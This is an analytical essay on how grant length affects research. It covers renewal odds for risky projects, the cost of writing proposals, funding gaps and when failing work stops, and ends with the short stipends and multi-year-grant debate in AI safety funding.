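Even a modest penalty can have a large effect if a project meets it repeatedly. Suppose that safe work has a 50 per cent chance of renewal each time and risky work has a 40 per cent chance. These are assumed figures, with a gap near the top of the range that Azoulay and Greenblatt found. A project that needs three renewals then survives with probability

- safe: 0.5³ = 12.5%
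- risky: 0.4³ = 6.4%

The next table applies the same figures to a project that needs twelve years of funding.

| Length of each grant | Renewals needed | Safe project survives | Risky project survives | Risky project's chance as a share of the safe one's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 1 | 50% | 40% | 80% |
| 4 years | 2 | 25% | 16% | 64% |
| 3 years | 3 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 51% |
| 2 years | 5 | 3.1% | 1.0% | 33% |

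Most risky projects would face a smaller penalty than this. In Azoulay and Greenblatt's data, moving from the middle to the riskiest tenth lowered the chance of renewal by at most about 4 percentage points. With a gap of that size, a risky project would survive three renewals 9.7 per cent of the time, more than three-quarters as often as a safe one.

The calculation also assumes that each review is independent of the last, which is unlikely. Suppose half of risky projects have a 50 per cent chance at every review, because their panels don't mind risk, and the other half have a 30 per cent chance. The average at the first review is still 40 per cent, but 7.6 per cent of the projects survive all three, because those with sympathetic panels are more likely to remain. The penalty might also disappear once a risky idea has started to work. Azoulay and Greenblatt found no sign that the penalty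 shrinks at later renewals, but they measured risk from each cycle's papers, so their result doesn't show what happens to one bold project over several reviews.

A funder that reviews more often would probably also renew more often, and this matters more than either of those points. If it held three reviews instead of one, but renewed 79 per cent of safe projects each time, about half would still survive all three. If the penalty for risky projects stayed at 10 points, 33 per cent of them would survive instead of 40. But if the penalty fell to a little under 6 points, they would do no worse under three reviews than under one. Shorter grants therefore disadvantage risky work only if the penalty at each review doesn't shrink enough to offset the extra reviews. It might not shrink at all, because risky work often has less to show at an early review. Azoulay and Greenblatt adjusted for the length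 of each funding cycle but didn't compare the penalty in short and long cycles, which their data might allow.

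## The cost of applying, reviewing and waiting between grants

Even if reviewers treated safe and risky work alike, short grants would mean that researchers wrote proposals more often, reviewers had more of them to read, and more labs ran short of money while waiting for an answer. Longer grants save some of that time, but the saving is limited because people without a grant still apply every year.

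### How long a proposal takes

Von Hippel and von Hippel (2015) found in *To Apply or Not to Apply* that an average proposal to NASA, NIH or NSF took 116 hours of the lead researcher's time and 55 hours of colleagues' time. They surveyed 113 astronomers and 82 psychologists in late 2012. Proposals that took longer were no more likely to succeed. The respondents estimated their hours from memory, but a scientist who timed a few proposals reports a similar 80 to 100 hours each in *If You Can't Measure It, You Can't Manage It*.

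Surveys in other countries give higher figures. *Can't We Do Better?* (Schweiger, 2023) found that a new proposal for Austrian energy research took about 50 working days. At a success rate of around 17 per cent, each funded project required nearly 300 days of writing. Schweiger also cites Herbert and colleagues, who surveyed applicants to Australia's main medical research funder in March 2012. A new proposal took them 38 days and a resubmission 28, although the answers covered only 16 per cent of the proposals.

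*The costs and benefits of research grant funding peer review* (Pollitt, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) provides the newest large estimate. In 2022 and 2023, the researchers surveyed applicants, reviewers and panel members at the British research councils for medicine and for engineering and physical sciences. The median lead applicant spent 25 days on a proposal, and the median co-investigator spent 6. Outside reviewers spent about 5 hours on each proposal, and panel members spent 33 hours preparing for a meeting.

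At the salaries of the people involved, an application cost £24,445 for an average request of £849,030, or 2.9 per cent. Only 23 per cent of applications succeeded, so the cost as a share of the money awarded was

0.029 / 0.23 ≈ 13%

Applicants bore 89 per cent of this cost, so reviewing was a small part of it. The total excludes the funder's administration, and only 11 per cent of the people contacted replied.

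American professors also spent 8 per cent of their working time on proposals, or 19 per cent of their research time, according to a survey published in 2008. *Some Tradeoffs of Competition in Grant Contests* (Myers, 2024) used the same survey of professors as Myers's work with Tham and found a higher figure, about 7 hours a week, or 15 per cent of working time. But that figure covers only the 64 per cent of active researchers who planned to seek funding. The average for all active researchers would be about 4.4 hours.

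### When applying stops being worthwhile

At a 20 per cent success rate, a researcher who applies once a year has a 51 per cent chance (0.8³) of winning nothing in three years. Von Hippel and von Hippel expect many people to give up by then. They suggest that researchers avoid programmes with success rates of 20 per cent or less unless they have better odds than most or can write at least two proposals a year.

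This threshold depends on how long people will keep applying, not on how much the grant is worth. At 171 hours a proposal and a 20 per cent success rate, each award takes an average of 855 hours of work on proposals, or about five months of full-time work. That is a very long time to spend for one year of funding, but it may be acceptable for five.

Previous winners also had better odds. Fifty of the respondents had applied in both 2009–11 and 2012 and knew their 2012 result. Of the 35 who had won funding in 2009–11, 17 won again in 2012, compared with one of the other 15.

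### What longer grants save

Suppose a funder can support half of all researchers at any time, and everyone without a grant, or whose grant is about to end, applies once a year. If grants last *D* years, one funded researcher in *D* reaches the end of a grant each year. The yearly numbers, as a share of all researchers, are:

- new awards: 1/(2*D*)
- applications: 1/2 + 1/(2*D*)
- success rate: awards / applications = 1/(*D* + 1)

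| Grant length | Applications per researcher per year | Success rate | Average time without funding after a failed renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.00 | 50% | 2 years |
| 2 years | 0.75 | 33.3% | 3 years |
| 3 years | 0.67 | 25% | 4 years |
| 5 years | 0.60 | 16.7% | 6 years |
| 7 years | 0.57 | 12.5% | 8 years |

Replacing one-year grants with five-year grants would cut total applications by 40 per cent. Grant holders would apply a fifth as often, but the unfunded half would still apply every year. Most of the reduction comes from lengthening very short grants. Going from three years to five, which is roughly what many of NSF's grantees wanted, would cut applications by only 10 per cent.

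If half of researchers are funded at any time, longer grants benefit that half and harm the rest. Under one-year grants, a researcher who loses goes two years without funding on average. Under five-year grants, the average is six years, which is long enough to end a career. The wait is even longer if recent winners have an advantage. For example, if half of those whose five-year grants are ending win again, everyone else has a 10 per cent chance of winning each year and waits ten years on average.

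Some unfunded applicants would probably stop applying. If a fifth of them did, the success rate for five-year grants would rise to 20 per cent and the saving in applications would rise to 50 per cent. But part of that saving would come from people leaving the competition, and perhaps research.

### How competition could cancel the saving

The calculation assumes that an application takes the same time regardless of the grant's value. If a proposal for a five-year grant took two-thirds longer than one for a one-year grant, the saving would disappear. Gross and Bergstrom (*Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, 2019) give a reason to expect longer proposals when fewer people can win.

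In their model, each researcher has an idea of value *v* and decides how strong a proposal *x* to write. A stronger proposal has a better chance *η*(*x*) of winning, but takes time that would otherwise go into research. This cost, *c*(*v*, *x*), is lower for better ideas, which are easier to argue for. Writing also sharpens the idea, which recovers a share *k* of the cost. The researcher chooses *x* to maximise

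(*v* + *v*₀) × *η*(*x*) − (1 − *k*) × *c*(*v*, *x*)

where *v*₀ is the value of winning for its own sake, such as prestige or promotion.

If reviewers could rank proposals perfectly, the researcher with the weakest winning idea would have to put as much effort into the proposal as the grant was worth. With any less effort, they could lose to someone with a slightly worse idea who wrote a stronger proposal. All the winners would write equally strong proposals, but those with better ideas would do so with less effort and keep some of the grant's benefit. When few can win, the winners' ideas are closer in value, and competition uses up more of what the grants are worth.

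The next table applies this to the success rates for one-year and five-year grants. It uses Gross and Bergstrom's illustrative figures, in which ideas are worth between 0.25 and 1 and good ones are rare. It also assumes that reviewers are perfect and that applicants place no value on winning for its own sake.

| Share of researchers who can win | Average value of a funded idea | Research lost to writing, per award | Net gain |
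|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (one-year grants) | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| 16.7% (five-year grants) | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.19 |

The values are per year of funding. Longer grants would go to better ideas, but the research lost to writing applications would rise by about 70 per cent instead of falling by 40 per cent. Real reviewers are less accurate, which reduces the loss because polishing an application further does less to improve its chances. But if researchers care enough about prestige, a competition with few winners can take more away from science than it contributes.

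Gross and Bergstrom didn't fit the model to data, and the evidence on effort is mixed. Australia's medical research funder halved the length of its application in 2014, and researchers then spent more time on proposals, which supports the model. But Pollitt and colleagues found evidence against it: applicants for the largest quarter of grants spent a median of 15 days, the same as applicants for the smallest quarter. Effort probably responds somewhat to competition, but not enough to eliminate the 40 per cent saving.

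Applications for small grants can also take little time. *Streamlined research funding using short proposals and accelerated peer review* describes an Australian scheme for health services research in 2012 and 2013, with typical budgets of AU$60,000 to AU$75,000. Applicants spent about 7 days on a proposal and got a decision in six to eight weeks. Applying once a year at 7 days per proposal takes less than a third of the time needed to apply 0.6 times a year at 38 days per proposal. A funder with short forms, as AI safety funds tend to have, can therefore make short grants without taking much of its applicants' time.

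Another remedy is a partial lottery, in which reviewers remove the weaker proposals and the funder draws winners from the rest. In Gross and Bergstrom's model, the net gain per award then depends only on how many proposals enter the draw. If a funder of five-year grants let half of all applicants into the draw, its net gain would rise from 0.19 to 0.29, although the average funded idea would be worth less.

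In 2024 a German foundation received 6,033 short expressions of interest in a €50 million programme for innovation in higher education. Before peer review, it chose 500 applicants by lot and invited them to write full proposals. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that the process cost 8.4 per cent of the budget, and that it would have cost 26.3 per cent if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so. The second figure relies on applicants' own reports of whether they would have written one.

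### Whether writing proposals is wasted time

Myers replies to Gross and Bergstrom that writing a proposal is partly research. In a 2018 survey, American scientists who competed for federal grants said that 38 per cent of their proposal time contributed directly to their scholarship. This is close to the third that Gross and Bergstrom already assume applicants recover. Myers mainly adds that other people benefit too, for instance when an idea developed for a proposal leads to a paper sooner. Applicants ignore that benefit when they decide how hard to work. If it is large enough, tougher competition increases the total value of a funding programme, and a lottery would reduce it.

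He supports this with professors' plans for the next five years. Professors who expected to spend an extra hour a week seeking grants planned only about 6 minutes less research, after adjusting for the money they expected to win and their other characteristics. An extra hour of teaching, administration or other duties was associated with over 20 minutes less research. In his preferred analysis, the effect of seeking grants was too small to distinguish from zero.

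This is weaker support than it looks. The analysis holds other duties constant, so if an hour spent on proposals takes only 6 minutes from research, most of the other 54 minutes must come from the professor's own time. Professors may work longer weeks to protect their research. When Myers used differences in competition between fields to better isolate cause and effect, the estimates became imprecise. Ten per cent more time on fundraising could mean anything from 2 per cent less research to 1 or 2 per cent more.

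Applicants do see some benefits. In Pollitt and colleagues' survey, 80 per cent said that applying had sharpened their thinking to some extent, and 85 per cent that it had helped them find collaborators. But Myers assumes that later hours on a single proposal add less than the first ones, and the same is probably true of later proposals. A first proposal may force a researcher to work out a plan, while a fifth annual proposal for the same project is unlikely to add much. The scientific value of writing proposals therefore justifies occasional applications better than yearly ones.

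### When the money stops between grants

A researcher who wins renewal can still run out of money if the new grant starts after the old one ends. *Science, interrupted* (Tham, 2023) used payment records from American universities and found that a little over 20 per cent of the renewed R01s in its data had a gap of more than 30 days. Gaps arise partly because NIH often doesn't know its budget when the financial year begins, and its institutes handle that uncertainty differently. When government shutdowns disrupted grant-making in 1996, more than 40 per cent of the National Cancer Institute's renewals had a gap, compared with just over 10 per cent at the institute for allergy and infectious diseases.

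Tham compared labs that had a funding gap with labs whose grants were renewed on time. Among labs with only one R01, those with a gap spent 52 per cent less over 16 months and 96 per cent less in the worst month. In the month after the old grant ended, they paid 87 per cent fewer people from their NIH grants. Spending took about nine months to catch up. These figures somewhat overstate the cuts, because labs that know their renewal is coming can start spending the new money early, and because Tham couldn't see emergency support from universities.

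Labs with more than one R01 kept their spending steady, though they paid about 22 per cent fewer people in the month after the old grant ended. Their grants usually end at different times, so one can cover salaries while another is delayed. But this protection takes a lot of work, since each grant needs its own applications, and it is mainly available to researchers who are already successful.

Funding gaps can drive people out of research. In *Scientific Talent Leaks Out of Funding Gaps*, Tham, Staudt and colleagues (2024) linked the university records to tax and census data. In labs with a single R01, a gap made staff 3 percentage points (40 per cent) more likely not to be working in the United States. About half of these people seem to have left the country permanently. Those who kept working in the US earned 20 per cent less than staff whose labs had no gap. The researchers found no such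 effects in labs with several grants.

Tham found no measurable effect on the labs' publications, but the estimates were imprecise. A lab can write up old results while it waits for money, and losing a trained postdoc may not affect its papers for years.

Shorter grants mean more renewals, and each renewal can leave a gap in funding. If one in five successful renewals involves a gap, a twelve-year project has a 36 per cent chance of at least one gap with four-year grants, and a 91 per cent chance with one-year grants. Slow decisions make this worse. NIH takes 8 to 20 months to fund a successful application, so even in the fastest case, someone with a one-year grant would need to reapply within four months of starting to avoid a gap.

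Both studies cover only grants that NIH eventually renewed, so they leave out labs that lost their funding for good. Such losses have probably become more common. NIH issued 12,588 grants in 2025, compared with an average of 16,099 a year over the previous decade, according to ITIF's *US Brain Drain Threatens Scientific and Biopharmaceutical Leadership* (2025).

### Proposals written with AI

Language models can draft much of a proposal, which should reduce the time it takes to apply. The best evidence so far concerns what happens to the proposals rather than the time saved. *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact* (Qian, Wen and colleagues, 2026) studied about 5,700 confidential proposals, including rejected ones, that two large universities sent to NIH and NSF, as well as 131,000 public awards.

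The study estimated how much of each abstract AI had modified by comparing its wording with abstracts from 2021 and with versions of those abstracts rewritten by a language model. AI use rose sharply from 2023. The study then measured how much each abstract differed from work the same agency had funded the year before. The table compares high and low AI use (the 75th and 25th percentiles), mostly across different proposals from the same researcher.

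| With high AI use | NIH | NSF |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | about 4 percentile points lower | about 5 percentile points lower |
| Chance of winning | about 4 percentage points higher | no clear difference |
| Papers in the first year or two | about 5% more | no clear difference |
| Papers in the most-cited 5% | no clear difference | no clear difference |

Changes in writing style don't seem to fully explain the loss of distinctiveness. When Qian and colleagues had a language model rewrite old abstracts without changing the science, the abstracts stayed about as distinctive as before. But researchers may use AI more often for proposals that were already conventional, so the study doesn't prove that AI made their ideas more conventional. The data also end in 2025, before today's much more capable models arrived.

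It is unclear why AI use was associated with success at NIH but not at NSF. The difference in publications remained when the researchers looked only at biomedical and clinical research, so subject alone does not explain it. In Kellogg Insight's *AI Could Help Researchers Get Funding* (2026), Qian suggests that NIH's preference for strong preliminary results may play a part, or that NSF projects may take longer to produce papers. If NIH's panels do favour proposals that resemble earlier winners, AI makes such proposals easier to write, and researchers who have to apply often stand to gain the most from using it.

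Writing proposals faster may not leave researchers with more time either. If AI halved the time it takes to write a proposal and everyone responded by applying twice as often, applicants would spend as long on proposals as before, and reviewers would have twice as many to read. The funder would make the same number of awards, so with five-year grants the success rate in the earlier calculation would fall from 16.7 to 8.3 per cent.

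## Do short cycles make it easier to stop failing research?

Every new application takes time, but it also gives the researcher and the funder a chance to stop work that is going badly. Whether short cycles end more failing research depends on who decides to stop it. A researcher can drop an idea in the middle of a grant and spend the remaining money on something else, or finish the grant and apply with a different idea. The funder can also decline to renew, even if the researcher wants to continue.

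A long award to a person makes it easy to drop an idea midway. An HHMI investigator who loses faith in a project in the second year has five years of salary left and can start another without asking anyone. But HHMI, which asks only for a broad account of the work, is unlikely to end that investigator's support so early. Ricón, on Nintil, contrasts it with DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, which sets specific milestones and so may well cut a project after a year.

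Short project grants make it easy for funders to stop supporting failing research, since the grants soon run out. But they make it harder for researchers to stop, since researchers have promised a specific project and have little time to produce results from a different one.

### Letting a grant run out

A funder that ends a grant early has to give reasons, disappoint someone it chose and perhaps admit that it chose badly. When a grant expires, the researcher has to make the case for continuing. In theory, staged funding is valuable because it gives the funder the right to stop, but that right helps little if the funder is unwilling to use it.

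ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency modelled on DARPA that funds risky energy technology, rarely ends projects early, even though it supervises them closely. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017), programme directors meet every team at least once a quarter and rate each project green, yellow or red. Red means the project has missed important milestones and may not recover. The report adds that the law requires programme directors to recommend ending projects that fail to meet expectations.

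Yet ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 projects early, or 6 per cent. The true rate may be higher, because only 234 projects were complete by the end of 2015, according to the same assessment, and 25 out of 234 would be 11 per cent. Either way, 39 per cent of projects had at least one red quarter, so most of those that got into serious trouble carried on.

By comparison, 55 per cent of the NIH grants in Azoulay and Greenblatt's study were not renewed. This suggests that expiry stops far more work than active management does, but the work it stops is not necessarily failing, because NIH turns down many good renewal applications for lack of money and some researchers never apply.

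ARPA-E's patience may also have been sensible. About a third of red projects had improved by the next quarter. If that chance stayed the same however long a project had been red, the share improving within six months would be

1 − 0.66² = 56%

A rule that ended every project after one red quarter would therefore have stopped many that were about to recover. Some of these recoveries may only reflect easier targets, though, because programme directors can revise milestones. At least 45 per cent of projects had a milestone added or removed.

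*Know when to fold ‘em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) uses ARPA-E's internal data to study these adjustments. Staff often changed projects, especially their timelines, and responded more to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that lost time or money were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without a cut. This may be because staff were good at spotting weak projects, although the cuts themselves could also have disrupted the work.

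It is less clear whether reluctance to confront people keeps bad projects alive. If it did, a new programme director, with no attachment to a predecessor's choices, should be more willing to end them. About 70 per cent of ARPA-E's projects changed programme director at least once, and the National Academies found no relationship between changing director and early termination. But only 25 projects were terminated early, so the National Academies could easily have missed a relationship.

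### Why a researcher might hide a failure

Short cycles could also make failing research last longer. Suppose a researcher with a three-year grant must reapply after 22 months and realises after 12 that the idea won't work. A new idea that needs 18 months to show results wouldn't produce any in time for the application. The researcher may do better to stick to the promised plan, present weak results as progress and hope the reviewers don't notice. With a seven-year grant, the same researcher would have plenty of time to start again.

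How much this matters depends on whether reviewers notice. Suppose researchers can tell after nine months that an idea has failed. Those with one-year grants all keep quiet, which wastes the last three months of the grant, and the funder renews each time with probability *r*. The expected waste, in months, is

3 + 12*r* / (1 − *r*)

A researcher with a five-year grant who keeps quiet wastes 51 months, but assume that after five years the failure is too obvious for the funder to renew. If a share *s* of these researchers switch to something better as soon as they know, the average waste is

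51 × (1 − *s*)

The table shows how large that share must be for five-year grants to waste no more time than one-year grants.

| Chance that a hidden failure wins renewal | Months wasted with one-year grants | Share of five-year holders who must switch promptly |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 94% |
| 25% | 7 | 86% |
| 50% | 15 | 71% |
| 80% | 51 | 0% |

If reviewers are hard to fool, short grants waste less than long ones unless nearly everyone with a long grant is willing to drop a failed idea. If reviewers miss half of the failures, long grants waste less once just over 70% of their holders drop failed ideas.

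The argument about hiding failure rests on incentives, and there is little evidence on how researchers respond to them. Myers and Tham asked professors what they would do with a longer grant, but not whether it would make them quicker to drop a failing project.

Funders can make it safer to admit failure. When an ARPA-E team misses a milestone, the programme director tries to find out what the team has learned and may change the target, postpone it or drop it. The team still has some reason to look successful, because its funding is at stake every quarter.

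### What a refusal stops

Researchers may continue a project after a funder declines to renew its grant. Most unsuccessful applicants for NIH's Pioneer Award went ahead with at least part of their research. However, they were applying for the first time, and a lab that loses an existing grant may be in a worse position to continue.

Tham and colleagues studied delays rather than refusals, but they expect larger disruptions to do more harm. A refusal probably breaks up some labs permanently, whether or not their research was failing. Tham and colleagues suggest telling researchers earlier how likely they are to win renewal. This would give a lab time to wind down a project or find other support, much as HHMI's phase-down does.

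### Data that could settle the question

None of these studies compares how often failing research stops under grants of different lengths. In 2021, Ricón looked for evidence on whether grants of one, two or ten years work better and found hardly any.

A good comparison would follow projects instead of grants, so that a project on its third one-year grant could be set against one in the third year of a five-year grant. For each month *t*, it would measure

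stopping rate = projects that stop in month *t* / projects still running when month *t* begins

The records would have to show who decided to stop a project and why, and whether the work continued with other money. They should also list changes of aim during a grant, grants closed early at the holder's request, and money returned, since these are the clearest signs that researchers gave up on an idea themselves.

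A high stopping rate isn't necessarily good, because a funder could achieve one by ending every project. Outside experts who don't know each grant's length would therefore need to judge, at fixed dates, which projects are failing. Researchers could then compare how quickly failing projects stop under short and long grants, and how many promising ones stop too.

ARPA-E's records might allow a first test of this. Its projects started with terms of six months to four years, and all received quarterly ratings. One could check whether projects with short original terms were more likely to end within a year of their first red rating. However, the agency and the teams agreed on those terms, so short and long projects may have differed from the start. Engineering targets also make failure easier to see than it is in most research.

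### Who changed course when deep learning arrived

Machine learning offers a rare chance to see who gives up an established line of work. In December 2012, a neural network called AlexNet achieved a breakthrough in image recognition, and deep learning, which uses large neural networks, soon displaced older statistical methods. Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published at ICML or NeurIPS, two of the field's leading conferences, in the decade before AlexNet. They scored from 0 to 100 how closely each researcher's new papers at those conferences resembled their earlier ones, and called this persistence.

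The most productive researchers changed least. Each extra paper in one year was associated with a persistence score about 3 points higher the following year, while having well-cited papers made very little difference. People in large or long-standing teams also changed less.

After 2013, a persistence score 10 points higher was associated with a drop of about 1.8 percentile points in a researcher's citation rank, but also 0.28 more papers a year. Before 2013, persistence had no clear link with citations. The decline of older topics explains about a fifth of the drop in citation rank. When Bao and colleagues compared 926 matched pairs of researchers, the more persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year. Their citation rank was about one point lower, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

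Persistence was therefore not clearly a mistake. When Bao and colleagues multiplied the number of papers by their citation rank, the product still rose with persistence. A researcher who expected a renewal panel to count papers would have had good reason to carry on.

The penalty was also slow to appear, staying close to zero from 2013 to 2015 and then growing until 2022. A panel reviewing a three-year grant at the end of 2015 would have seen a productive researcher whose citations had not suffered, so a short cycle would have forced a decision before there was much evidence.

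The study has no data on grants, so it can't show whether the end of a grant led anyone to change direction. Bao and colleagues suggest that funders' preference for established lines of work may have held researchers back, but they can't separate that effect from the effort of retraining or a preference for publishing more. The study also doesn't track people after they stopped publishing at the two conferences. The number of researchers in the data fell from 1,398 in 2012 to 588 in 2015, and those who left tended to have weaker records.

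The older methods were being overtaken, not failing. Before 2012, neural networks looked more like failing research, since most of the field had long thought them impractical. A funder quick to stop unpromising work in 2005 might well have stopped the research that later transformed the field.

### Two endings in AI alignment

In AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems act as people intend, some research has stopped because the money ran out and some because the results disappointed. *I'm leaving AI alignment* (2020) is an independent researcher's account of a four-year attempt to enter the field from southern Japan. Paul Christiano, an established alignment researcher, funded him for nine months between January 2019 and January 2020. The researcher then applied to the Long-Term Future Fund and the EA Foundation Fund. Both turned him down, and he decided to look for software work.

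He seems to have stopped because he ran out of money. He had been running experiments on how well a method of training AI under supervision works when the supervisor makes mistakes, and nothing in his account suggests that they had shown the idea to be wrong. AI Safety Camp, a programme in which teams carry out research projects, had even chosen his proposal for one of its teams, but he couldn't find the money to support himself during the programme.

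He doesn't blame the funders, because he thinks his results were too weak, he knew too few people who could vouch for him, and he lacked training in mathematics and machine learning. The funders may have been right about his prospects, but their refusals didn't establish whether the idea was sound. Money was only part of why he left. He could have gone back to part-time work and kept trying, but he no longer felt like it, because research left him "full of doubt" about whether his work was useful.

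His own diagnosis partly supports the worry about short funding. He regrets trying from the beginning to produce results and get hired, instead of spending two or three years learning the basics, and jumping between areas. But he was under that pressure from 2016, well before he received a grant, so the length of his funding can't be the whole explanation.

A team at Google DeepMind turned away from research on sparse autoencoders because of its results. Sparse autoencoders break an AI model's internal activity down into a large dictionary of simpler concepts, and many researchers hoped to use them to understand AI models. In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported testing whether these concepts could help detect harmful requests, including requests disguised in ways absent from the detector's training data. A linear probe, a much simpler detector trained directly on the model's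 activity, was nearly perfect. Detectors using about 20 of the autoencoder's concepts did clearly worse on the unfamiliar requests, and extra training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The team didn't consider this result enough to change direction by itself, but other groups had found similar problems. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) showed in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match sparse autoencoders even at some tasks where the autoencoders had looked promising, such as finding flaws in a dataset. The two studies aren't fully independent, because two of the five people who wrote that paper also belonged to the DeepMind team. Smith and colleagues made fundamental work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool. By December 2025 the team had moved away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models and towards more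 practical problems, as its members wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

These researchers were company employees, so they had no grant about to end and didn't need the old agenda to look successful to win another. Their position was closer to an HHMI investigator's than to that of someone with a one-year project grant, which fits the view that security makes it easier to drop an idea. But they also had managers who could redirect them and colleagues with other projects to join, which may have made stopping easier too. Secure teams that persist with a failing agenda don't publish announcements about it, so this case doesn't show how often security leads researchers to stop.

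Company teams also change direction for reasons other than failure. Anthropic's interpretability team moved away from trying to fully understand neural networks and towards work that could help with AI safety within 18 months. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) attributes the change partly to a growing need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and catch it as it happens.

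People still disagree about whether the DeepMind team stopped at the right time. *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising* calls the wider loss of enthusiasm an overcorrection. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, argues that researchers can understand most neurons directly, even in very large models, and that the field turned to tools like sparse autoencoders because it misread early evidence. If he is right, the team had good reason to drop sparse autoencoders but may have given up too soon on the larger goal of reverse-engineering models.

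## One-year and shorter grants in AI safety

The independent researcher in southern Japan had nine months of funding, which is more than most people in AI safety get from a single grant. Some theorists have still worked for years on short grants because the same funder kept renewing them. Evidence on how short grants affect research comes from grant records and from people who give or receive the money. Nobody seems to have compared similar researchers on short and long grants.

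### How long the grants last

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), which closed in 2026, was for years a main source of funding for individuals. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports on the 327 grants it paid between January 2022 and April 2023. Most of the grants are summarised in one line each, and 103 of these summaries give the grant's length.

| Length | Grants | Share | Median sum |
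|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 months | 36 | 35% | $13,300 |
| 6 months | 29 | 28% | $36,000 |
| 7 to 9 months | 6 | 6% | $39,300 |
| 12 months | 25 | 24% | $80,000 |
| Over 12 months | 7 | 7% | $96,000 |

The median length is six months. Only three of the 103 grants gave a researcher 18 months or more for work other than a doctorate. The longest grant, at five years, paid $3,000 to keep a copy of a dataset in an Arctic archive. Many of the grants with no stated length covered one-off costs such as a computer or a conference, so the table describes stipends better than the fund's overall spending.

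Short grants often came in series. Max Kaufmann, an early-career researcher, received $7,000 in April 2022, a four-month grant of $20,000 that November and a nine-month grant of $45,000 in March 2023. Alexander Turner, who was more established, received three grants of about $30,000 between 2020 and 2022. In 2023 the fund approved $115,411 for a team he led and $220,000 for a year of his own work.

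The Transformative AI Fund, which replaced the LTFF, also concentrates on small, early projects. It describes its funding as "tolerant of failure", meaning that most grants can achieve little as long as a few do very well. This differs from tolerance in Manso's sense, because a fund can accept losing its money on a six-month grant and still refuse to renew it.

In early 2025, Coefficient Giving, a much larger funder then called Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for technical AI safety research. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. The funder expected single projects to last six months to two years. It also offered start-up money for new academic labs and general support for research organisations, so researchers who wanted more security could look for it through an employer.

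Individuals who want several years of guaranteed funding mostly have to do a doctorate. Support from the Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is guaranteed in advance, and doctoral students can usually count on three to five years of funding. A few other grants also last more than a year. ARM Fund's *Grants*, a list of awards that the LTFF's managers recommended, includes two years of funding for surveys on AI governance.

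### Why funders keep them short

The LTFF could rarely afford to promise much more. In July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve and had recently been spending about $1 million a month. Promising ten researchers three years of funding at the median rate for a one-year grant would have committed it to $2.4 million.

The fund also raised its bar when funding for the field shrank at the end of 2022. Under the new bar, it would have rejected 28 per cent of the grants it had made earlier that year. A grantee whose work was as good as before could therefore have been refused a second grant.

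Money is more plentiful now, but it may not be more secure. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80 per cent of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on a draft thought the chance was, if anything, above 10 per cent. Much of the money for AI safety comes from these companies' employees, and Chen suspects that other major donors are heavily invested in AI too. The risk of a crash is a reason for funders not to promise money they don't yet have. But researchers on yearly grants bear that risk themselves, so it also makes a promise of longer funding more valuable to them, provided the funder sets the money aside in something safer than AI shares.

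The other main reason for short grants is that many applicants are untested. A guest manager of the LTFF said in an online discussion that the fund was often keen to pay people for about six months to try alignment research, and could keep supporting those who did well. It usually paid grantees about 70 per cent of what they might earn in industry.

The earlier formula for staged funding shows why a trial like this can be good value. Suppose the trial costs $36,000 and two further years cost $160,000, in line with the fund's median grants, and that the fund renews a quarter of the people unsuited to the work. If only one applicant in five is suited, a trial is better value than promising everyone two and a half years as long as the fund renews at least 41 per cent of the suitable people. If 95 per cent are suited, as might be true of applicants with strong records, the fund has to renew at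 least 86 per cent of them. A trial is therefore a good way to find new researchers, but it saves little on people the funder already knows.

### The debate over multi-year grants

In about August 2023, Ryan Carey, an AI safety researcher, asked on the EA Forum whether funders should support people for longer. Carey founded the forum, a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with its members' money and careers. He had heard that organisations and individuals with substantial track records still had to apply for funding every year, and he proposed grants of two to five years.

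Carey expected longer grants to save time for applicants and evaluators and to let researchers plan further ahead. But he thought the main benefit would be career security, which people value more as they get older and have children. He suggested that grantmakers might overlook this because most of them have permanent jobs. He also argued that security can be cheaper than better pay or a nicer office. Some applicants had gone years without a rejection and would probably return money they didn't need, so giving them longer grants would waste little.

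Austin Chen of Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, disagreed. He argued that a funder that gives one senior person $300,000 for three years can't use the money for years two and three to back a better newcomer. He added that funds like the LTFF and his own raise money to spend over the next year, and that donors complain if the funds hold it longer.

How much a funder loses by committing its money depends on what it would have done otherwise. Take Chen's $300,000, paid at $100,000 a year, and let *r* be the chance that the funder would have renewed a one-year grant each time. The expected amount that the funder would rather have spent elsewhere is

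$100,000 × (1 − *r*) + $100,000 × (1 − *r*²)

If *r* is 50 per cent, this comes to $125,000, which is a serious objection to a three-year grant. If *r* is 90 per cent, it is $29,000, and the time saved on two applications offsets part of that. Chen's argument is therefore strong for newcomers and fairly weak for the people Carey had in mind.

Chen also suspected that security makes people less productive, and gave government workers, tenured professors and employees of big technology companies as examples. S.E. Montgomery, who had lived on grants, replied that a lot of evidence shows insecurity harms both productivity and health. The research on tenure found that output levelled off after tenure but novelty rose, which doesn't clearly favour either view.

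Montgomery left grant-funded work in large part because it lacked job security, a complaint other grantees had often made. Montgomery argued that funders who offer only short grants miss people with children, relatives to support or large mortgages. One account can't show how many researchers leave for this reason, and people who are content with short grants have less reason to join such a discussion.

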